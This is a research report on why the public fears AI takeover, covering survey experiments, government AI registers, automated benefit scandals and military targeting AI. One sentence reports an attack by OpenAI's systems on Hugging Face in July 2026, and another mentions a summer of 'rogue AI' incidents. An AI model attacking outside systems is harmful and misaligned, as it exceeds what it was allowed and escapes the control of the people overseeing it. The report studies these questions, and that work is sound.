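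*Great Expectations?*, a paper on what people expect from social robots, describes research in which people worried about robots replacing humans or escaping their control, and observes that these fears all match typical science-fiction scenarios. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI. But the resemblance doesn't show that fiction causes the fears. Screenwriters choose plots that already frighten people, and people can easily come to worry about losing control of a powerful machine without seeing a film about it.

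In an experiment they describe in Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested the influence of fiction by asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Some respondents read the term "killer robots" instead of a neutral one. Half of the sample first said which science-fiction films and series they had seen, so that these would be fresh in their minds when they gave their views on the weapons. The other half answered the film questions afterwards.

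Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but this doesn't show that science fiction caused their opposition, since people who worry about technology may enjoy films about it. Among the most devoted viewers, the reminder made opposition stronger. Because Carpenter and Young assigned the reminder at random, this is some evidence of a causal effect, but only for a small part of the population. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, most gave moral or practical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

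The experiment is evidence against the idea that mentioning the Terminator is enough to frighten the public. It tells us less about the effect of growing up with such films, because almost every respondent had been exposed to them for decades before the survey, and researchers can't find a comparable group of Americans who haven't been. Fiction may well shape how people picture AI takeover, but the evidence that it causes their fear is weak.

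### News coverage

Hilliard and colleagues also blame negative news coverage. Some outlets may be negative, but *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites an analysis of articles from The New York Times and related sources that found coverage of AI had consistently been more optimistic than pessimistic. The analysis predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't describe the news of 2026, but it does show that people can fear AI even when coverage leans optimistic.

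*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence on the effect of news. Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items, all in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ.

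Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those who had read headlines about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the headlines must have caused the difference, but it was small, at about 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance given the number of tests the researchers ran.

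Even after reading about the end of humanity, participants worried more about present harms. They thought AI was more capable of causing bias, misinformation and job losses than a catastrophe, and that these harms were more likely within ten years. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd because extinction would be far worse than bias or job losses. Some participants may have given a high rating to anything that sounded bad.

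Hoes and Gilardi had designed the experiments to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline statistically significant and disappeared in the third. Gilardi concluded, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public debate should not treat present harms and existential risks as alternatives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that distraction could still happen elsewhere, such as in what governments fund or regulate.

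Five alarming headlines shifted participants' views only slightly, which could give some comfort to officials who want to calm the public. However, the experiments measured the effect of only a few minutes' reading, and people may see such headlines every day for months. The participants also answered in 2024, when the threat sounded more remote than it does now.

A series of smaller surveys found larger effects. *AI x-risk in the news* asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after they read or watched a real news item about the danger of extinction from AI. An item from The Economist raised the typical answer by more than 2.5 points. The effect may be larger because people saw a full item instead of headlines. It may also be larger because people who answer the same question before and after an alarming item can easily guess which answer the researchers expect.

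Some campaigners doubt that such messages have much lasting effect. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public action. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge the speed of exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is close to them, such as their jobs. This fits the Zurich finding that people worry more about present harms, although a message can frighten people without moving them to act.

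### Warnings from researchers and executives

*The Social Amplification of Risk* describes scientists as among the first to pass on signals about a risk, and for AI they may have been the most important. Neri and Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) examined Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. It found that the risk Twitter users came to associate with AI was mainly existential risk, which became a popular subject after the last quarter of 2014. It traced this to public statements by experts, not to any disaster. According to *Position*, actual harms from AI did not go viral in the same way.

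This evidence about timing is stronger than a mere resemblance but weaker than an experiment. Other things also changed after 2014, including AI itself, and Twitter users are not typical of the public. Still, the finding is plausible for AI takeover in particular, because no takeover has happened and almost all news about whether one is coming comes from people who study AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of what an audience at Harvard University thought before and after hearing a warning about AI. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk there on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn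 from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. This wording is closer to the definition of takeover than that of most national polls. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. This overstates the change, because the median could only move by whole ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

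Listeners who were new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. The average rose by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, too few to show a trend. Listeners also became more confident in their answers, whether or not they had changed them.

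The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and was already worried before the talk began. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers nearly the same question, the median answer was 5%. So the Harvard numbers don't measure how afraid the public is. They are also weak evidence of how the talk would affect a random group of Americans. There was no comparison group, people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker helped write up the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Still, the hour of argument probably influenced the people who changed their answers afterward, at least for that evening.

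It is less clear how warnings affect people who only see them in the news. Kasperson and colleagues expected the public to believe independent scientists more readily than an industry's press office. AI executives are an unusual case because they represent the industry but say its product is dangerous. Some listeners will believe them because the warning seems to go against their own interests. Others may suspect a sales pitch, and Hoes and Gilardi mention the criticism that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. The Reuters/Ipsos polls on loss of control showed no obvious jump after the warnings of September 2026.

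### Signal events

A signal event is an incident that changes how people see a risk by more than its direct damage would suggest, because it seems to show what may come. Kasperson and colleagues compare a train crash with a small accident in a nuclear reactor. The crash may kill many people but cause little public concern, because people understand trains and know roughly how often they crash. The reactor accident may hurt nobody but still cause alarm if people take it to mean that the operators don't understand or can't control what they have built.

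Kasperson and colleagues also list what the public may infer from particular events. When officials or company executives resign for reasons of conscience, people may conclude that those in charge are hiding the risks. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits this example, although he was a researcher, not an executive. The attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the reactor example, since it suggested that a leading company did not have its own systems under control. Reassurance from officials is also on the list. When regulators announce that a contaminant in drinking water poses very little risk compared with other dangers, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about those who will be harmed.

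It is hard to establish whether the events of 2026 increased the fear. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to make the danger better known. It suggests that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years, and that faster progress in AI and a summer of "rogue AI" incidents may be responsible, but acknowledges that there are too few data points to be sure. Awareness is also different from fear, since someone can know the argument and reject it.

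The incidents, the resignations and the executives' warnings all came within about three months, so no poll can separate their effects. Researchers could separate them better with an experiment that gives some people an account of an incident, others an account of a warning and a third group neither.

### Does the fear come from ignorance?

Hilliard and colleagues' emphasis on education reflects the knowledge-deficit model, the idea that people fear or reject a technology because they don't know enough about it and will agree with the experts once they do. If the model is right, people who know AI well should fear it less, and people who learn about it should become less afraid.

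In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This gap seems to support the model. Even the heavy users were not especially optimistic. Another 29% of them expected a positive impact, and most of the rest thought good and bad would balance.

Age tells a different story.

| Age | Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Used AI many times or almost every day | Expected a negative impact on the US |
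|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 89% | 37% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 70% | 29% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 69% | 21% | 30% |

Adults under 30 had heard the most about AI and were the most negative about it, while people over 65 had heard the least, used it least and were the least negative. The gap was slightly wider in Annenberg's spring survey, at 53% against 32%, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But young people also have their own reasons to be negative. In the summer survey, 69% of them expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with 50% of people over 65, and many have a whole career ahead of them.

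Using AI also makes less difference to people's particular worries than to their overall view of it. Heavy users were much less negative than non-users about AI in education (31% against 49%), but the two groups were almost equally negative about its effect on jobs (57% and 58%) and privacy (69% and 68%). Users seem to have found something they like about AI and kept their other worries. If using AI had taught them that their fears were unfounded, we would expect them to be less worried about jobs and privacy too. Use may affect fear of takeover differently.

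People's attitudes may also affect whether they use AI. Those who think AI is dangerous or distasteful are less likely to open a chatbot, so non-users would be more pessimistic even if using AI changed nobody's mind. People's jobs could also influence both use and attitudes. Those in well-paid office jobs may use AI because their employer supplies it and feel hopeful because they expect to gain from it.

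Annenberg's two rounds show possible signs of this sorting. Between spring and summer, the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users with a negative view rose from 46% to 54%. Heavy users became fewer and less negative, while national opinion hardly changed. This pattern could arise if some disappointed users stopped using AI and joined the non-users, although the changes within each group are small enough to be chance. Since Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice, it could check whether those who started using AI became more hopeful afterwards.

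*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found that trying a chatbot for the first time shifted people's immediate attitudes but did not necessarily change their view of AI in general. Their hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same. A pleasant conversation with a chatbot may therefore improve only people's opinion of chatbots.

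The model fits experts better, since they see less risk in AI than the public does, both in the German study and in Pew's surveys. But experts are divided on takeover in particular, and learning their views would not necessarily make people less afraid. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16% because some researchers gave very high numbers.

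At Harvard, people who had read a lot about the danger started the evening with much the same estimates as people who had read little. The newcomers became more afraid after learning more about AI from a man who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone. An hour with an optimist might have had the opposite effect. The effect of a lesson on AI seems to depend a good deal on what is taught and who teaches it, but the knowledge-deficit model accounts only for how much people know.

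## What do civilian agencies use AI for, and what harm has it done?

The proposal to reassure people by talking about everyday government AI depends on most of it being ordinary. Official registers show that this is largely true of administrative use, meaning civil work such as tax, benefits, permits, correspondence and records. But ordinary uses can also do a lot of damage, as when agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan automated their checks on benefit claims and wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people for money.

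### What American agencies report

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists into one inventory. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that the 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most (447), followed by NASA (425) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (367). An entry might be one laboratory's experiment or a tool that thousands of staff use, so the total doesn't show how much work AI does.

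AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 758 science entries in OMB's file, more than in any other category. Administrative functions (424), information technology (394), law enforcement (285) and health (272) come next. Benefits processing has only 56, though agencies left the category blank for many entries. Fewer than a third of the entries, 1,040, were for systems in full operation. Another 1,479 were in development or on order, 440 were pilots, and agencies had retired 314.

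The total rose by 69% from 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), but part of the rise comes from a change in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to newly listed research projects, not to any major change in how NASA uses AI. Without NASA, the rise is about 50%. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% because it used a preliminary 2024 count of 1,757. The final 2024 count was 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

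Agencies classed 445 AI uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences. Veterans Affairs has almost half of them, including tools that summarise clinical data and a voicebot for its call centre. Health and Human Services classed only 2 of its 447 uses as high-impact. Under President Biden, the test was whether AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, and 16.5% of uses met it.

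Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the new definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, pointed out that it can be hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision that a person makes with its help. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier class since 2024, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

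The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems at other agencies and most basic research. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may also certify that they use AI for 20 common purposes, such as sorting email, drafting documents, summarising meetings, writing code and managing cybersecurity, without counting each instance. The total therefore undercounts the ordinary uses that officials would mention to reassure people. Agencies may withhold entries if publishing them would conflict with law or policy, but OMB forbids withholding them to hide a legal violation or avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counted 24 systems that agencies had declined to describe.

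### What British departments report

Britain's register is much smaller because most office software falls outside it. Central government bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) counts a tool as influential even if it only sorts or scores cases for a person to decide, so its test is broader than the American one for high-impact uses.

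The policy exempts chatbots that officials use to summarise meetings, internal helpdesk bots, and models that forecast overall demand for a service. Departments can remove details that might help people cheat a system or endanger national security. In rare cases they can keep a tool's existence secret.

The government launched the standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. By May 2025 the register held 59 records, but departments had added 53 of them in the previous year, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). They had therefore added only six in the first two and a half years. *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), compiled outside government by the legal charity Public Law Project, had reached 55 tools by October 2023, although some of these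 might not meet the official criteria.

The official count has since risen to 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found 136 records from 73 public bodies. The Government Digital Service, which is responsible for the standard, describes the result in *Working in the open* as a full picture of central government services. But its 2025 target covered only tools that departments had identified by that March, and left out the many public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. When a member of parliament asked how many AI tools central government was running, Murray (2026), a technology minister, replied in *Government Departments* that no single reporting mechanism counts them all.

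### How much time AI saves

Some of the best official evidence that administrative AI helps comes from British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs much of the benefits system, gave Copilot to 3,549 head-office staff between October 2024 and March 2025. DWP (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 of them with those of 2,535 colleagues without it, adjusting for differences in job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that users saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated their job satisfaction and the quality of their work about half a point higher on seven-point scales than those colleagues did.

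The result is favourable, but staff volunteered for the trial or colleagues nominated them, so they may have been unusually keen. Nobody measured their work before the trial, and all the savings are their own estimates.

The Department for Business and Trade had less positive results when it gave 1,000 staff the same assistant for three months. It asked them to keep a diary of how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Evaluators then reduced the estimated savings by the time staff spent on results they didn't use or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. By this measure, Copilot still saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document, but scheduling and generating images each took about half an hour longer. Most users were satisfied, but *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity.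 It had collected little data on that question.

The evaluators also watched six people do assigned tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and scored the accuracy of the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
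| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Staff reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but when observed, people who used it for this were slower and made more mistakes. With so few participants, differences in skill could explain the result, but it is a reason to be careful with self-reported savings.

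Trials with stronger designs have produced smaller estimates of the time AI assistants save. The estimate was 26 minutes a day in a trial of 20,000 civil servants that had no comparison group, and 19 minutes in DWP's trial, which had one. The tax authority HMRC assigned 3,000 licences at random and estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. The staff and their work also differed between trials, so the design may not explain the whole gap. Newer assistants may save more time.

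Saving officials a few minutes a day is worthwhile across a whole civil service. But the evaluations by DWP and the Department for Business and Trade looked at convenience for officials, and neither measured whether the public got faster or fairer decisions. DWP left its Jobcentre staff out of the trial. The systems that did serious harm were used in decisions about the public, where a mistake could leave someone without their income.

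### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive a childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to choose whom to check. The model scored applications for risk based on patterns in earlier cases, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand.

The model treated a parent who was not a Dutch citizen as a higher risk. Amnesty International found in 2021 that it also gave officials no reason for a high score, so they had to look for a fault without knowing why the parent was under suspicion. Officials then made the errors far more damaging by reading the law to mean that a parent who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Special fraud teams also treated all the customers of certain childminding agencies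 as suspects.

Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but the model did not select all of them. The harsh treatment began around 2005, years before the authority introduced the model, and continued until 2019.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, worked for years to expose the scandal, together with journalists and two members of parliament. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which it had upheld until then. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Victims receive at least €30,000, though many have waited years for a decision on their full losses. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality.

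### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules and no machine learning. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the tax office's yearly total. If the two did not seem to match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the yearly total by 26 and used the result to calculate a debt.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and request repayment.

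Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. At its height, the scheme raised about that many in a week. People had to find years-old payslips to prove they owed nothing, and many simply paid. *Designing transparency for government AI* lists Robodebt among several controversies and argues that secrecy about the algorithms made many of them worse.

In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. The government had collected A$751 million of this. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts.

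The scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019, when the government gave up defending income averaging in a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato. It refunded what it had collected, dropped the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. By then the royal commission had found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law.

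### Michigan's MiDAS

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, also followed fixed rules. The state's unemployment agency introduced it in October 2013 to look for conflicts between people's claims and their employers' records. It could then find a claimant guilty of fraud and start collecting the money without any employee reading the file.

One of its errors resembled Robodebt's. The system could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, counting wages in weeks when they had no work. When it found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding a job. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could treat that as grounds for finding fraud.

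People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt. The agency later reviewed about 63,000 fraud findings from this period. It overturned 85% of those that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of those that had involved an employee. The false accusations affected roughly 40,000 people.

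The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court. It had made them for less than two years. It refunded about $21 million. Another lawsuit went to the state's supreme court, and in 2022 Michigan agreed to settle it for $20 million. State law now requires an employee to examine the facts before the agency can find anyone guilty of fraud.

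### AI in US federal cost-cutting

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created to cut federal spending, wanted to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no background in health care, wrote a program that asked a language model, the technology behind today's chatbots, to mark contracts as "munchable" if they did not directly support patient care.

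ProPublica obtained the code and reported on it in June 2025. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often contained little about the work. The model also got basic facts wrong, valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000.

The program marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Department staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything, and Lavingia said nobody should run his code and simply follow its output. It is therefore unclear how many cancellations resulted from the model's output, or how much they harmed patients.

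This case is much less well documented than the benefit scandals, and no court or inquiry has measured its effects. But it shows how much an official register can miss. Brookings notes that the federal inventory does not account for AI that DOGE deployed.

### Did people lose control?

Robodebt and MiDAS did little more than compare records and do arithmetic, and the Dutch model only ranked applications. These systems did harm without seeking power, because agencies used them to accuse people far faster than anyone could check the accusations, and then left the accused to prove their innocence. A Dutch parent could not find out why the authority suspected her, and the official with her file might not know either.

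These people had a formal right of appeal in all three places, but they lacked contestability, a practical way to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Some people in Australia had their debts overturned on appeal, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, where it might have received a binding ruling, and kept averaging everyone else's income for two more years.

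Requiring a person to approve an action before the system takes it, known as having a human in the loop, did not solve the problem either. Dutch officials reviewed the applications that the model selected. In Michigan, findings that involved an employee were wrong about half as often as automated ones, but 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The two groups of cases may also have differed in difficulty, so the whole improvement can't be credited to the employees. Reviewers add little protection when they lack time, an explanation and the authority to disagree.

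Whether this counts as a loss of human control depends on which people are meant. Ministers and senior officials kept control. They chose the rules, received warnings, and stopped when a court case or scandal made it too difficult to continue. The harsh Dutch policy was older than the model. On this view, governments used machines to exercise power over citizens, which is close to the opposite of an AI takeover. A government that behaved better could have prevented the scandals with the same technology.

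The people affected lost control over decisions that shaped their lives, and to some extent the agencies did too. A caseworker who has to read each file may notice that a rule produces absurd results, and can complain or refuse to apply it. Automation removed many of those opportunities. This resembles an early step in the gradual takeover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions respond less to people as they need fewer of them. The resemblance is limited, because lawyers, journalists, judges and legislators outside the agencies could still force a change. It took them about two years in Michigan, four in Australia and well over a decade in the Netherlands.

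Agencies have only partly built these lessons into their current systems. American rules require high-impact systems to have safeguards such as testing, monitoring and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. Yet Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. AI Analytics counted 445 high-impact systems, but agencies had to answer the question about appeals only for systems in full operation. They gave an answer for 128, reporting that 16 had an established appeal process, that 78 had one in progress, and that the requirement did not apply to the other 34.

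The definition of high-impact could also exempt a system like the Dutch one from these requirements. Dutch officials investigated the parents the model selected, then decided what those parents owed. An American agency with a similar model could argue that the model was not the principal basis for any decision and so did not need the safeguards. In Britain, the same model would need a public record, because the standard covers tools that score cases for people to decide.

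## What do armed forces use AI for, and what harm has it done?

The US federal AI inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, so it cannot show how much of the military's AI does ordinary work. Court records, official statements and news reports describe uses ranging from predicting when an engine will need repair to helping select targets in Iran in 2026. One of those targets was a primary school, where American missiles killed more than 150 people.

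### Lethal force and machine decisions

Armed forces' uses of AI can be sorted by whether they involve lethal force and by how much the machine decides. The machine may only advise, act once a person approves, or act alone. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) combined these two distinctions into six scenarios for a survey in nine countries, where fully autonomous lethal force had the least support.

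| | AI advises, a person acts | AI acts after a person approves | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No lethal force** | Forecasting repairs, planning supplies, drafting documents, analysing intelligence | Fixing a software flaw once an engineer agrees | Blocking an attack on a computer network |
| **Lethal force** | Recommending targets | Firing an interceptor once an operator agrees; steering a drone to a target that its operator chose | Intercepting missiles in automatic mode; drones that choose their own targets |

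To reassure people, officials would mostly mention the uses in the top row. Armed forces use AI to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it in time, and to move supplies to where units need them. The Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, also gives staff chatbots for office work. Mistakes in these uses can be expensive, and a bad repair forecast could cause a crash, but any airline or large office might make similar mistakes.

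Intelligence analysis is harder to classify, because an analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise intercepted messages isn't using force, but the summary may help someone else decide whom to bomb. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack other countries' computer systems.

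The best-known American system for selecting targets is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images, into one picture and recommends targets. An Army unit that used it before 2026 needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?*

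Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to check each of Lavender's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders would bear more of the responsibility, but the danger to people in Gaza would be no lower.

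"Autonomous drone" can mean several things. For many of the drones Ukraine calls autonomous, an operator picks the target and software then steers the drone through the last stretch, where Russian jamming often cuts the radio link. A drone that searches an area and picks a target by itself belongs in the bottom right corner of the grid. The two kinds may differ only in their software.

### Why "defensive" is an unstable label

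Defensive uses of AI are meant to detect, block or absorb an attack. Armed forces have the strongest reason to let a machine fire by itself when they are intercepting missiles, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds for a decision. Few people object to shooting down a missile about to hit a city, but a missile shield in automatic mode is in the same cell of the grid as the "killer robot".

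During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, hit two friendly jets by mistake. On 23 March, a battery's radar picked up a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy Hornet.

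The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes for the first accident. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover many models from around the world. The Tornado's identification system, which answers a radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view of the sky. Their training covered how to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

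In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance throughout the war, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the system as largely automatic, noted that operators were trained to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. As with Robodebt, the danger came from acting quickly on a crude classification.

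More human control is not always safer, however. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them.

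People can also die when defences fail to fire. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, an Army review found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. AI did not cause these deaths, but such attacks give commanders a reason to want defences that detect more threats and react faster.

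The label "defensive" is also unstable because the same technology can be used for defence or attack. Software that recognises tanks in video can warn soldiers that one is approaching or guide a drone into it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, which is useful both for fixing them and for breaking in. Even if an official truthfully calls such a system defensive, the military may later use it to attack.

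### What US policy requires of people

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop or ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A commander or operator can exercise judgment before the weapon selects a target, for instance by deciding where and when to switch it on.

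Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. But the directive exempts some systems, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases or ships against sudden or very large attacks. The exemption makes sense if there is no time for a person to approve each shot, but it also means that some of the most automated weapons get less scrutiny because they are defensive.

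When a person approves each action, the protection depends on how carefully they check the machine's advice. People sometimes rely too much on automated advice, even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. People also sometimes make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

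This is encouraging for the idea that training helps. But the cadets took a voluntary survey that typically lasted 12 minutes, with no lives at stake, which is very different from having to approve hundreds of targets before an attack. The experiment also can't show that West Point's teaching caused the difference, because people who choose a military career may already differ from others.

### AI and the Minab school strike

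The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on its AI system Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The military confirmed using advanced AI tools but said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

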